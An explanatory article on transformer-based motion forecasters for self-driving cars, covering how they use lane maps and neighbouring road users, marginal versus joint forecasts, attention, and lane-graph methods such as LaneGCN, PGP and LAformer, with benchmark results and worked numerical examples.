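# Transformer motion forecasters for self-driving cars and their reliance on lane maps and neighbouring road users

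## What a motion forecaster does

A motion forecaster is the part of a self-driving car's software that predicts where nearby road users will go in the next few seconds. For example, a self-driving car is waiting to turn right from a side road onto a main road. Another car is approaching from its left at 10 metres per second, 30 metres from the junction. A vehicle ahead of that car is braking, and a cyclist is riding alongside it on the right. If the approaching car goes straight, it will cross in front of the self-driving car, which has to wait. If it turns right into the side road, it must first let the cyclist through, and a gap may open behind the car.

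Each vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian in the scene is an *agent*. The model predicts the future motion of the approaching car, which is the *target agent*. The vehicle ahead and the cyclist are its *neighbours*. *Context* is everything the model receives besides the target's own past motion, mainly the neighbours' tracks and a map of the lanes. A forecaster that ignores the cyclist may still predict the right turn but will probably get the timing wrong.

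### Between perception and planning

*Scene Transformer* (Ngiam, Caine and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers have traditionally split driving into three jobs. Perception detects and tracks objects from cameras and lidar (laser range sensors), motion prediction forecasts what the other agents will do, and planning chooses the car's own path. Ngiam and colleagues point out that the split is imperfect because the jobs depend on each other. If the self-driving car edges out of the side road, the target may brake, so the forecast depends on the plan it is supposed to inform. *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* (2025) examines this two-way influence and tests ways of giving a forecaster a goal and a route, so that the same network can also plan.

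Systems now on the road separate forecasting less sharply from the rest of the driving software, but they still forecast. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the software in the company's driverless taxis. A sensor encoder and a vision-language model feed a single "World Decoder", which predicts other road users' behaviour, produces the map and generates the car's own trajectory. A separate validation layer then checks that trajectory. Tsui's slides in *ML at Waymo* (2026) still list agent predictions and driving actions as distinct outputs. Some research planners drop the separate forecast. For example, *Driving on Registers* (2026) presents a transformer that goes from camera images to the car's own path without an elaborate intermediate representation, which leaves engineers no forecast of a cyclist's movements to inspect.

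### What goes in and what comes out

*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, one of the field's main benchmarks, which defines the task. The dataset records each agent ten times a second. Each record holds the centre, size and heading of a box around the agent, the agent's velocity, and a flag for moments when distance or an obstruction prevented measurement. The map represents lane centres, lane boundaries and road edges as *polylines*, lines stored as sequences of points, here half a metre apart. It also includes crosswalks, stop signs and the state of each traffic light. The task is easier than real driving in one respect, because the tracks are cleaner than those a car's own perception produces live. An offline system produced them using the whole recording, including later moments.

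The model must predict the next eight seconds from one second of this history. It outputs K candidate trajectories, called *modes*, each with a confidence score. K is six on the Waymo benchmark (*MotionLM*, 2023). At ten steps a second, that makes 480 future positions and six scores for a single target. nuScenes, the other benchmark relevant here, uses data from Boston and Singapore, sampled twice a second, and requires predictions six seconds ahead.

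*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving based on Multi-Head Attention* (Messaoud, Deo and colleagues, 2020) writes the quantity to estimate as P(Y | S, M), the probability of the target's future positions Y given the past tracks S and the map M. The K modes summarise that distribution. According to *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), their scores need not add up to one, since a planner can work with the ranking alone. A forecast of this kind, for one agent at a time, is called marginal, while a joint forecast covers the futures of several agents together.

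The model predicts six futures, although the recording contains only one, because a single prediction tends to blend the possibilities. Suppose the training data contain many approaches like the one at the junction, and the driver turned right in half of them. A model with a single output, penalised for its distance from the recorded path, does best on average by predicting something in between. Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues at Uber observed this in *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018). Near an intersection, their single-output model predicted roughly the mean of going straight and turning right. In the junction example, that path mounts the kerb at the corner, where hardly any driver would go.

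Adding more outputs does not fix this by itself. Cui and colleagues first trained three modes on their average error, weighted by each mode's probability. The error six seconds ahead was 4.13 metres, against 4.14 for a single output, because the modes had collapsed into one another. They then found the mode closest to the recorded path in each training example, moved only that mode towards the path, and pushed its probability towards one. The error fell to 2.31 metres because each mode could now specialise in one manoeuvre. Most later forecasters use some version of this method, but Zhou and colleagues still describe a drawback in 2026. Modes that are not the closest get little training, so a model may output near-duplicates with scores that barely distinguish them.

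### The forecast that uses no context

The simplest forecaster assumes that the target keeps its present velocity, so the predicted position after t seconds is the current position plus t times the velocity. It uses neither a map nor information about neighbouring road users. Over the first second, it is hard to improve on this by much. In Cui and colleagues' tests, a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that extrapolates motion similarly, had an error of 0.54 metres after one second, compared with 0.34 metres for a neural network with a map. After six seconds, the errors were 10.58 and 4.14 metres.

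In the junction example, the constant-velocity forecast puts the target 80 metres further on after eight seconds, 50 metres beyond the junction. The forecast path runs through the braking vehicle and includes no right turn or pause for the cyclist. If the target ends up ten metres into the side road, the forecast endpoint is wrong by about 51 metres.

On the Waymo data, Ettinger and colleagues measured an average error for vehicles of 11.0 metres with the constant-velocity baseline, against 1.34 metres with a recurrent network (one that reads the track step by step) given full context. This comparison favours the network, because its score counts only the best of six predictions, while the baseline made just one. The benchmark also favours targets that depart from a straight path or constant velocity, whereas most vehicles in ordinary traffic keep to both. On nuScenes, with one prediction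 each, the gap is much smaller. Messaoud and colleagues report 4.61 metres for constant velocity and 3.69 for the most probable trajectory of their best model, which used both map and neighbours. An "oracle" that picked the best of four simple motion rules in hindsight also scored 3.69.

A cleaner way to measure what context adds is to train the same network with and without it. Ettinger and colleagues did so, with six attempts throughout:

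| Context given to the network | Average error for vehicles, metres |
|---|---|
| None | 2.63 |
| Neighbours | 1.67 |
| Map | 1.54 |
| Map and neighbours | 1.36 |
| Map, neighbours and traffic lights | 1.34 |

Either the lane map or the tracks of other road users alone removes most of the error that the two remove together. The information they provide must therefore overlap, perhaps because the tracks of other cars already show where the lanes run. For pedestrians, the five versions differed far less, with errors between 0.63 and 0.74 metres. Two years earlier, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) had found in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* that a model assuming constant velocity could predict pedestrian motion better than the best neural forecasters of the day.

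A map doesn't help if the model follows it too literally. *Context-Aware Timewise VAEs for Real-Time Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2023) includes a baseline that keeps every vehicle in its lane. Its error on nuScenes was 5.45 metres, worse than the 4.61 metres for constant velocity, because drivers change lanes. Averages can also hide how much neighbours matter. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) observe that a target's own past is informative most of the time, while interactions are sparse and brief but can be crucial when they occur.

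### From map images to polylines

The map is a *high-definition map*, far more detailed than the one in a navigation app. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as having centimetre-level accuracy and defines it as a list of lane segments, each with a position, attributes such as a speed limit, and the changing state of its traffic light. People have traditionally annotated such maps offline, which is hard to scale. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *VectorMapNet*, therefore trained a network to draw the map's polylines from the car's own sensor data.

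Around 2018, forecasters received the map as an image. Cui and colleagues drew the lanes and surrounding agents from above, in colour, on a 300 by 300 pixel image that covered 60 metres each way. They passed this image to a convolutional network of the kind used for photographs. Such a network combines neighbouring pixels first and distant ones only later, if at all, so a lane 50 metres ahead may have little effect on the forecast. Drawing the map as an image also discards structure, such as which points belong to the same lane.

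*VectorNet* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) replaced the image of the scene with vectors. It treats every lane line and every agent's track as a polyline and cuts it into short vectors, each storing its start, end, attributes and polyline number, with all coordinates centred on the target. A small network condenses each polyline's vectors into one list of numbers. A second stage lets all the polylines exchange information directly, however far apart they are. On Argoverse, a benchmark of driving scenes picked for interesting behaviour, the error after three seconds fell from 4.49 metres with the best image network to 3.67. On Waymo's in-house data, which contain many stationary vehicles, the two tied at 1.00. VectorNet needed 72,000 parameters against the image network's 246,000, and about 0.04 billion arithmetic operations per target against 10.6 billion. Unlike VectorNet, the image network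 can reuse its computation across targets, but even with 30 vehicles in the scene VectorNet needs several times fewer operations.

Gao and colleagues also removed the inputs one at a time. The three-second error on Argoverse was 5.24 metres with no context, 3.94 metres with the map, and 3.84 metres with the map and neighbouring road users. Adding the neighbours to the map therefore reduced the error by ten centimetres.

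### Attention, with two neighbours

VectorNet's second stage already used self-attention, the transformer's central operation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) had introduced the transformer for translating text. A transformer works on *tokens*, fixed-length lists of numbers that each represent one piece of the input. In translation that piece is a word or part of one, while in a forecaster it may be a stretch of lane or the cyclist's state at one moment. *Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022) uses a learned matrix for each kind of input to bring them all to the same length, so that a single network can process them together.

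From each token the model computes three vectors by multiplying it with learned matrices: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To update the target's token, it compares the target's query with the key of every other token, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions. For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

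Here d is the number of entries in each query or key, and QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. Dividing by √d offsets the growth of dot products as vectors get longer. Without it, very large scores would make softmax put nearly all the weight on one key, leaving little gradient to learn from.

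Take invented numbers with d = 4. The target's query is (2, 1, 0, 1).

| Neighbour | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Cyclist | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.27 |

The weights are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, each divided by their sum. If the vehicle ahead has the value (4, 0) and the cyclist (0, 4), the target receives (2.92, 1.08), which is mostly information about the vehicle ahead. If the target then slows and edges to the right, its query becomes (0, 2, 1, 2). The neighbours' keys stay the same, but the new query changes the dot products to 1 and 5, so the weights become 0.12 for the vehicle ahead and 0.88 for the cyclist.

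Attention weights always sum to one, so a layer that attends only to neighbouring agents must divide all its weight among them, even if the only neighbour is a parked van. A large weight does not prove a large effect on the forecast, because the value it multiplies may be close to zero.

Transformers run several such operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. Messaoud and colleagues' model takes the query from the target and the keys and values from a grid that combines the map and the neighbours. It assigns one head to each mode, so the head for a right turn can give the cyclist a large weight while the head for going straight gives a large weight to the vehicle ahead.

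### Encoder, interaction layers, decoder

Makansi and colleagues describe most forecasters as having three parts. An encoder summarises each agent's history, interaction layers add information about the other agents, and a decoder produces the trajectories. Many papers count the interaction layers as part of the encoder, but the steps happen in the same order.

In the junction scene, the encoder turns the tracks of the target, the braking vehicle and the cyclist into tokens. It does the same for each lane polyline, either separately or as part of a graph of lane connections. Interaction layers then combine information from these tokens. Scene Transformer (Ngiam et al.) alternates between attention across time within one agent's track and attention across agents at one moment. Its further layers use agent tokens as queries and map tokens as keys and values, leaving the map tokens unchanged.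 Wayformer's simplest version combines tracks, lanes and traffic lights from the start and applies self-attention to all of them.

Wayformer's decoder begins with K learned queries, one per mode, that are the same for every scene. Each query attends to the scene's tokens, and the model converts the result into a score and a path. The path consists of an expected position and a spread in each direction for every future step, so a mode is a sequence of probability distributions over position. For the approaching car, one query might yield a path straight across the junction with a narrow spread. Another might yield a slow right turn behind the cyclist, with a wide spread along the lane because the moment of turning is uncertain.

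## Forecasting one road user at a time

Wayformer's decoder predicts six modes for the approaching car and, in a separate run, six for the cyclist. One of the car's modes may be a prompt right turn, and one of the cyclist's may be riding straight on at full speed. Each forecast is sensible by itself, but if both came true, the car would hit the cyclist. Because the model scores each road user separately, its output doesn't show that this combination is unlikely.

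### Marginal, joint and conditional forecasts

Write X₁, …, X_N for the past tracks of all N agents, M for the map and Y_i for the future of agent i. A *marginal forecast* for agent i is then

P(Y_i | X₁, …, X_N, M)

The term "marginal" comes from probability tables, whose margins hold the totals for one variable alone. Marginal forecasts still take other road users into account, though the name can easily suggest otherwise. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) defines marginal prediction as using both the lane graph (a map of lane pieces and their connections) and nearby agents. In the formula, every neighbour's past appears to the right of the bar, as an input to the forecast. A marginal forecaster can therefore learn that drivers turn later when a cyclist is alongside. It does not model how the target's future relates to its neighbours' futures.

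A *joint forecast* covers those futures together:

P(Y₁, …, Y_N | X₁, …, X_N, M)

Each mode of a joint forecast holds one trajectory per agent, with a single score for the whole scene. In Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* challenge, entrants may submit up to six such modes for two interacting agents, and a mode counts as correct only if both of its trajectories end close to the recorded ones.

A *conditional forecast* adds somebody's future to the right of the bar, usually the path that the self-driving car plans to take:

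P(Y_i | X₁, …, X_N, M, Y_car)

At the junction, this gives one forecast for the approaching car if the self-driving car waits and another if it edges out.

### Two cars at a merge

Car A is in the through lane and car B is beside it on the slip road. One of them goes first and the other yields. Suppose that each goes first half the time, and that nothing in their past tracks shows which it will be. The correct marginal forecast for each car is then "goes" with probability 0.5 and "yields" with probability 0.5. The obvious way to get a forecast for the pair is to multiply:

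| Outcome | True probability | Product of the marginals |
|---|---|---|
| A goes, B yields | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A yields, B goes | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both go | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both yield | 0 | 0.25 |

Both marginals are exactly right, but their product puts half of the probability on a collision or a standoff, neither of which happens in this example. More data or a larger network would not fix this. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) makes the general point that multiplying per-agent forecasts captures the influence of the shared context but not the constraint that the futures must be consistent with each other.

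The size of the error depends on how clearly the past tracks show who will go first. If B is already braking, A might go first with probability 0.95. The product then gives about 0.90 to "A goes, B yields" and about 0.05 to each of the impossible outcomes, so roughly a tenth of the probability is misplaced instead of half. A marginal forecaster handles this case tolerably because its inputs include the braking. It does worst when the drivers have not yet settled who goes first.

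The table also gives conditional forecasts. If A is the self-driving car and plans to go, B yields with probability 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 under the true probabilities. Under the product, B yields with probability 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, whether A plans to go or to yield. Even the correct figure only describes what B did when A went first in the recordings, and B might act differently if A forced its way in.

### Choosing the best candidate per agent or per scene

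Most forecasters learn by moving only the mode closest to the recorded path. In Scene Transformer, Ngiam and colleagues switch between marginal and joint forecasting by changing what "closest" applies to. The network outputs several futures, each with a trajectory for every agent. Suppose that in one recorded merge A went and B yielded, and that the half-trained network offers two futures with these invented errors:

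| Future offered by the network | Error for A, metres | Error for B, metres | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: both go | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2: both yield | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Marginal training picks the best future for each car and then adds the errors, which gives 1 + 2 = 3. It makes small corrections to A's path in future 1 and B's path in future 2, and the network keeps predicting "both go" and "both yield". Joint training adds the errors within each future, then picks the smallest sum, which is 8 for future 2. It moves both paths in future 2 towards the recording, so A's path shifts from yielding to going. In the code, the two methods differ only in whether the minimum comes before or after the sum over agents.

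For any given set of outputs, the joint loss is at least as large as the marginal one, so Ngiam and colleagues call the joint task strictly harder. When they judged each vehicle separately on Waymo's validation data, the closest candidate's average error was 1.53 metres after joint training and 1.17 after marginal training. The joint model did worse as the number of agents to predict grew, while the marginal model's performance stayed steady. When they judged interacting agents together, the joint model did better, with an error of 1.72 metres for vehicles against the marginal model's 2.04. Its most probable futures also contained fewer overlapping agents.

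The same network produces conditional forecasts. Its input has a slot for every agent at every time step, including future steps, and a mask hides some of the slots. Hiding all the futures gives an ordinary forecast. Revealing one agent's whole future gives forecasts for the others conditional on it. Revealing only the self-driving car's destination gives forecasts of how everyone moves while it gets there. Ngiam and colleagues devoted a third of the training to each of these three tasks and found that ordinary forecasts stayed about as accurate as before.

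Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2024) make the same switch in *SceneMotion*, which has a different architecture. Scene Transformer represents all agents in one shared coordinate frame. SceneMotion first encodes the surroundings of each of eight agents from that agent's own position, so one scene supplies eight training examples. It then combines the eight encodings in shared attention layers and decodes six futures (modes) for the whole scene. To turn this joint model into a marginal one, Wagner and colleagues trained it further while choosing the best mode for each agent.

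They also tested whether the joint modes keep agents apart, by counting agents with a predicted position within 2.5 metres of another agent's at the same moment. With all six modes pooled, 29.4% of agents had such an encounter, against 6.6% in the most probable mode alone. Much of that gap comes from the pooling rather than from interaction, because six trajectories per agent create many more chances of a close pass. In a fairer comparison, they shuffled the trajectories at random among the six modes. The average within a mode was then 8.7%, against 6.7% with the learned pairing, so learning which futures belong together removed just under a quarter of the encounters.

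### Building joint forecasts from marginal ones

*RetroMotion* (2025) describes a transformer that produces both marginal and joint forecasts. A first decoder outputs marginal modes for up to eight agents. The model converts these trajectories back into query vectors, and attention layers let the queries of two interacting agents exchange information with each other and with the scene. A second decoder then outputs the joint modes. Six modes for each of agents A and B make 36 pairs, but the model decodes only six, matching A's first mode with B's first and so on. The other 30 pairs affect the result only through attention.

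At the merge, the first marginal mode may be "goes" for both cars. The second decoder works from both complete trajectories, so it can change B's into a yield. It can also make B slow down in the first second because of where A would be several seconds later. The paper's subtitle calls this flow of information from later points to earlier ones "retrocausal". On Waymo's interactive scenes, the joint modes clearly outscored the same model's marginal modes. *SHARP* (2026) similarly computes marginal modes first, then applies attention across all agents and across the modes of each.

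BeTop (Behavioral Topology) represents the interaction between agents directly. In *Reasoning Multi-Agent Behavioral Topology for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) borrow from braid theory, the mathematics of intertwined strands. For each agent, they express everyone's recorded future in that agent's coordinates and plot sideways position against time. A pair of agents is labelled 1 if their curves cross and 0 otherwise. The approaching car's curve crosses the cyclist's if the car turns right while the cyclist rides straight on, but not if both go straight on. Braids can also distinguish an agent that yields from one that makes others yield, but the training label records only whether the curves cross.

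The network learns to predict these labels together with the trajectories. In each decoder layer, a mode attends only to the agents with the highest predicted labels. Accuracy was highest with 32 agents and fell when more were kept.

Liu and colleagues compared their BeTop labels with Waymo's human annotations of interacting pairs. The labels were right for 96.7% of pairs, against 83.3% for a rule that marks the six nearest agents as interacting. Accuracy is a poor guide here, though, because a method can score well by rarely marking a pair as interacting. An attention-based method reached 95.1% accuracy but barely separated interacting pairs from the rest. Its area under the curve was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. BeTop scored 0.73 on this measure and the nearest-six rule scored 0.70, so BeTop's advantage over simple distance is small.

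BeTop's labels can also be used to train marginal forecasters. Adding them to MTR, a marginal transformer, reduced its average error from 0.605 to 0.594 metres. Adding them to EDA, another marginal transformer, raised the error from 0.571 to 0.574 metres, although both models ranked their candidate trajectories better. A forecaster can therefore learn during training which agents' future paths intertwine and still predict one agent at a time.

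### Is the pairing worth its cost?

Marginal forecasting is the more popular choice in competitions, according to *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026), although newer competitions have added joint tasks. Part of its appeal is that a few trajectories can represent many scenes. With six modes per agent, eight agents need only 48 trajectories, which combine into 6⁸ scenes, or about 1.7 million. Training is also simple, since each target needs only its own recorded path. Some joint models are slow, which *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* attributes to decoding futures step by step or refining them gradually from noise. *RetroMotion* cites 409 milliseconds for one model that refines from noise, against about 60 for its own.

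Defenders of joint models answer that nobody has to list all 1.7 million scenes. Ngiam and colleagues argue that interactions rule out most combinations, so a handful of joint futures can cover the realistic ones. Zhou and colleagues built a joint version of their forecaster that decodes all its modes at once, with attention between the agents inside each mode. It took about 48 milliseconds per scene and won Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge. They also object to multiplying marginals, on the grounds that scores learned for single agents do not reliably rank whole scenes.

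These models differ in so many ways that their results say little about joint forecasting as such. Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*, therefore started from one marginal model and changed it in stages, testing on Argoverse 2, a dataset with a six-second forecast. The endpoint errors below are averages over the agents in the best of six scenes:

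| Version | Endpoint error, metres | Collision rate | Time, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal modes, combined by product of scores | 2.46 | 0.94% | 31.6 |
| Same network, best mode chosen per scene | 2.52 | 0.93% | 16.3 |
| Per-scene choice with a transformer decoder | 2.20 | 0.85% | 19.5 |
| Generative model, most accurate variant | 2.01 | 1.53% | 22.7 |

The first two rows give marginal models some support. Switching the loss to whole scenes, the change that helped Scene Transformer, hardly affected collisions and made the error slightly worse. Giving each mode its own decoder network improved both figures, and also letting the modes exchange information, as in the third row, improved them further. The marginal version was the slowest because its forecasts had to be combined, even though its search kept only the most promising combinations at each step. Each extra agent added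 about 0.7 milliseconds, compared with 0.01 for the second version.

A joint model doesn't guarantee consistent futures either. The generative version, which draws random values for each agent and decodes them into a scene, had the lowest error but the most collisions. Konstantinidis and colleagues suggest that the draws sometimes combine unrealistically, which would be a mild form of the merge problem. The transformer decoder had a different fault. Training corrects only the best scene, so in one example some of the decoder's spare modes showed both vehicles suddenly reversing or stopping.

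The argument for consistent forecasts rests on how they affect the planner. Konstantinidis and colleagues warn that a car acting on conflicting forecasts may brake needlessly or carry out an unsafe plan. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) adds that scores computed separately for each agent can hide such conflicts. *Driving is a Game* (2025) argues that marginal forecasts suit its own planner better, because that planner works out the interaction itself. A joint forecast would commit the surrounding agents to one behaviour and force the planner to accept it, while marginal forecasts leave the alternatives open.

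Wang (2026), in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, isolated the effect of the pairing by removing it from a trained joint forecaster's output. As in the merge table, Wang combined every learned future of the self-driving car with every learned future of the surrounding traffic and weighted each combination by the product of the two futures' probabilities. This left each agent's own forecast unchanged, so per-agent scores could not change. Across 1,400 scenarios, selected to include many interactions, the planner chose a different action in 3.0% of route comparisons. The share rose to 8.1% when the planner gave more weight to futures that matched the plan under consideration.

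Wang found that removing the pairing made no clear difference to how well the chosen actions fitted the recorded traffic. This is weak evidence against pairing, because recorded drivers cannot respond to a car that acts differently, and the forecaster was small, with about 121,000 parameters. Removing the pairing also spread the planner's weight over more possible futures, and the experiment could not fully separate this effect from that of the pairing itself.

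## How the lane map enters the network

In the running example, the approaching car's lane lets it go straight on or turn right into the side road. A model has to get these options from the map, whether it forecasts one road user or several. A *lane graph* represents them explicitly. Its nodes are pieces of lane, and each edge records that one piece follows, precedes or lies beside another.

### The junction as a graph

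In *Learning Lane Graph Representations for Motion Forecasting*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2020) build a graph from lane centrelines, each stored as a sequence of points in driving order. Each straight segment between consecutive points is a node. A *successor* edge leads to a segment a car can drive onto next, and a *predecessor* edge leads back to one it could have come from. *Left* and *right* edges lead to the closest segment of the adjacent lane, if drivers may legally cross into it.

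With longer pieces and no left turns, the junction looks like this:

| Piece | Where it lies | Successors |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Main road, where the target is now | A2 |
| A2 | Main road, just before the junction | S and R |
| S | Straight across the junction | B |
| R | Right turn into the side road | C |
| B | Main road beyond the junction | End of map |
| C | Side road, leading away | End of map |
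| D | Side road, where the self-driving car waits | T |
| T | Right turn onto the main road | B |

The target's two options are the two successors of A2. B has two predecessors, S and T, because the target's straight-ahead path merges there with the self-driving car's path. C and D lie side by side, but no edge joins them because their traffic runs in opposite directions. If the main road had a second lane in the same direction, side edges would join each piece to the one beside it.

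In *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction Conditioned on Lane-Graph Traversals*, Deo, Wolff and Beijbom (2021) build the graph a little differently. Their nodes are lane snippets of similar length, each holding several points. They replace left and right edges with one type of edge, called "proximal", which joins snippets that are close together and point in similar directions. The direction requirement prevents edges between lanes that merely cross inside a junction.

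Nodes can also carry attributes. Deo and colleagues marked the points that lie on a stop line or crosswalk. Liang and colleagues left out traffic lights and signs, but suggested adding them later as extra nodes.

Many transformers, like VectorNet, receive the same centrelines as a set of polylines with no edges between them. The network then has to work out from the coordinates that A2 ends where S and R begin, and that a car leaving R can continue on C but not on D, a few metres away. It may well learn this, because the coordinates contain the information. A graph gives the network these connections directly and keeps unconnected lanes from taking up its attention.

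### Passing information along the lanes

Liang and colleagues' network, LaneGCN, uses the edges as channels. Each node starts with a list of numbers computed from its length, direction and position. With these lists stacked as the rows of X, one layer computes

Y = XW₀ + A_pre X W_pre + A_suc X W_suc + A_left X W_left + A_right X W_right

The W matrices are learned. Each A matrix describes one kind of edge and has a 1 in row j, column k if piece k is that kind of neighbour of piece j. For A2 the formula reduces to

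y(A2) = x(A2) W₀ + x(A1) W_pre + [x(S) + x(R)] W_suc

The layer therefore uses different weights for the road ahead and the road behind, whereas an ordinary graph convolution uses the same weights for both and loses the direction of travel.

One such step moves information by only one five-metre piece of lane, but at its present speed the target covers sixteen pieces in eight seconds. LaneGCN moves information further by using powers of the matrices. For example, in the square of A_suc, the row for A1 has 1s under S and R, the pieces two steps ahead. Each layer combines jumps of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pieces forwards and backwards with single steps sideways, and the network stacks four of these layers.

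The lanes also carry information about traffic. Each lane node takes in information from agents within seven metres, a second LaneGCN spreads it along the graph, and each agent then takes in information from the lane nodes within six metres of itself. If the vehicle ahead is braking on S, the numbers for S change, the change spreads back to A1, and the target receives it from there. Agents exchange information directly only after these steps, over distances of up to 100 metres.

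Liang and colleagues added these parts in turn and tested each version on Argoverse. The errors are for the endpoint after three seconds, with the best of six modes:

| Information available for the target | Endpoint error, metres |
|---|---|
| Its own track | 1.66 |
| Own track and neighbours | 1.29 |
| Own track and lane graph | 1.23 |
| Own track and lane graph carrying traffic information | 1.10 |
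| The same, plus direct exchange between agents | 1.08 |

Direct exchange between agents reduced forecast error by 37 centimetres when the model had no map, but by only 2 centimetres once the lanes carried traffic information. Most of the useful information about neighbouring agents could therefore reach the target agent through the lanes.

When Liang and colleagues replaced their own layer with an ordinary graph convolution, the error rose from 1.10 to 1.41 metres, higher than that of the model that had neighbours but no map. Part of the difference comes from shortcut connections that make the network easier to train, but distinguishing the kinds of edge and adding the long jumps each helped too.

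### Choosing a route first

LaneGCN condenses everything relevant to the target into one list of numbers, from which the decoder must produce both the right turn and the path straight on. PGP (Prediction via Graph-based Policy), by Deo and colleagues, first samples a route through the lane graph and then predicts a trajectory from the lanes along it.

At each node u, a small network scores every outgoing edge. Its inputs are the target's recent motion, the encodings of the two nodes and a flag for successor edges. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

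π(v | u) = exp(score(u, v)) / Σ_w exp(score(u, w))

The sum runs over all the edges that leave u, including one to an "end" state where the route stops. To train these probabilities, Deo and colleagues find the nodes that the recorded car passed through and add up the cost of each edge it took:

L_route = − Σ log π(v | u)

Suppose the model gives S a probability of 0.7 and R a probability of 0.3 at A2. If the driver went straight, the loss for that step is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36. If the driver turned right, the loss is −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20, and training raises the probability of R in similar scenes.

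About 30 of every 100 sampled routes would then turn right. For each sample, an attention layer uses the target's motion as its query and the nodes on the route as its keys and values. Those nodes include information about nearby agents, so the cyclist can affect a trajectory that turns right. The model also draws a random vector for each sample, so two trajectories on the same route can differ in speed; one might turn promptly while another waits for the cyclist. A clustering step then groups similar trajectories and returns the centre of each group as a mode.

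PGP's graph layers mix each node with its surroundings before sampling starts, so the routes are not fully separate, and the encoding of R also contains some information about S.

Earlier models conditioned each forecast on a possible endpoint. Deo and colleagues used whole routes instead, because several routes can lead to the same endpoint and because a plausible endpoint may be unreachable, for instance when a barrier blocks the turning lane. On nuScenes, the best of PGP's five predicted trajectories was off by 1.30 metres on average, against 1.45 for the best earlier entry. The recorded cars never left the road, but about 3% of PGP's predictions did, the same share as for that entry and less than half the 7% of Messaoud and colleagues' attention model.

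### LAformer, step by step

The transformer in *LAformer* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) estimates which short piece of lane the target will occupy at each future time step. It bases its predicted trajectories on the most likely pieces and does not use routes.

LAformer first slices the centrelines into segments of at most five metres, with a point every metre. The idea comes from *LTP* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which used sliced segments as fine-grained proposals for where a vehicle might go. According to the supplement by Liu and colleagues, each segment's data include flags for intersections, left-turn lanes, right-turn lanes and traffic control. They also include the position of the preceding point, which is the only lane-graph information the model receives, since it has no edges. LAformer uses only segments within 50 metres of the target, counting forward and sideways distance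 together. On nuScenes, a car that holds 10 metres per second will travel beyond these segments before the forecast ends.

Next, the model encodes every track and every segment as a list of numbers. Attention layers pass information between the tracks and the segments in both directions, and then between agents. The encoding of a segment in the right turn can then reflect the cyclist beside it.

The third step is the one that sets LAformer apart. For each future time step t, it gives segment j the probability

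ŝ_j,t = exp φ_t(h, c_j, A_j) / Σ_n exp φ_t(h, c_n, A_n)

Here h encodes the target's motion and c_j encodes the segment. A_j is the output of an attention layer whose query comes from the segment and whose keys and values come from the target's motion. A small two-layer network, φ_t, combines the three into a score for step t. The sum runs over all the segments, so the probabilities at each step add up to one.

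Take the moment three seconds ahead, when the target would reach the junction at its present speed, and consider only three segments:

| Segment | Invented score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First piece of the path straight on | 2 | 0.67 |
| First piece of the right turn | 1 | 0.24 |
| Last piece before the junction | 0 | 0.09 |

To train the scores, Liu and colleagues label the segment closest to the target's true position with 1 and all the others with 0. The lane loss adds up the mismatch over the future steps:

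L_lane = Σ_t L_CE(s_t, ŝ_t)

L_CE is binary cross-entropy, which assigns a loss of −log ŝ to the segment labelled 1 and −log(1 − ŝ) to each of the others. In the example, the loss at this step is about 0.78 if the car went straight on and 2.60 if it turned right. The labels come from the recording and the map, so nobody has to label anything by hand. However, the rule can pick the wrong lane where several overlap inside a junction. Deo and colleagues guarded against this by accepting only lanes that point roughly the way the car is heading, while LAformer uses only distance.

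The model then keeps the k segments with the highest probabilities at each step. In the example, with k = 2, it keeps the path straight on and the right turn and drops the last piece before the junction. Over nuScenes's twelve future steps, it keeps 24 entries, each with its probability. A further attention layer uses the target's encoding as the query and draws on all 24 entries.

A decoder produces the modes from the result. All the modes draw on the same pool of segments, whereas in PGP each sample has its own route. The segments kept at successive steps need not connect, so the decoder has to turn them into a drivable path. A second stage then uses the observed track and each predicted path to compute a correction to that path.

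Liu and colleagues measured how much each part of the method contributed on Argoverse. The baseline, which predicted from the tracks alone, had an endpoint error of 1.12 metres for the best of six modes. Scoring lanes only for the endpoint reduced the error to 1.03 metres, and scoring them at every step reduced it to 0.95. Adding the second stage reduced it further, to 0.92. The number of segments mattered less. Without the second stage, the error was 1.00 metres with one segment per step, 0.95 with two or three, and 0.96 with four.

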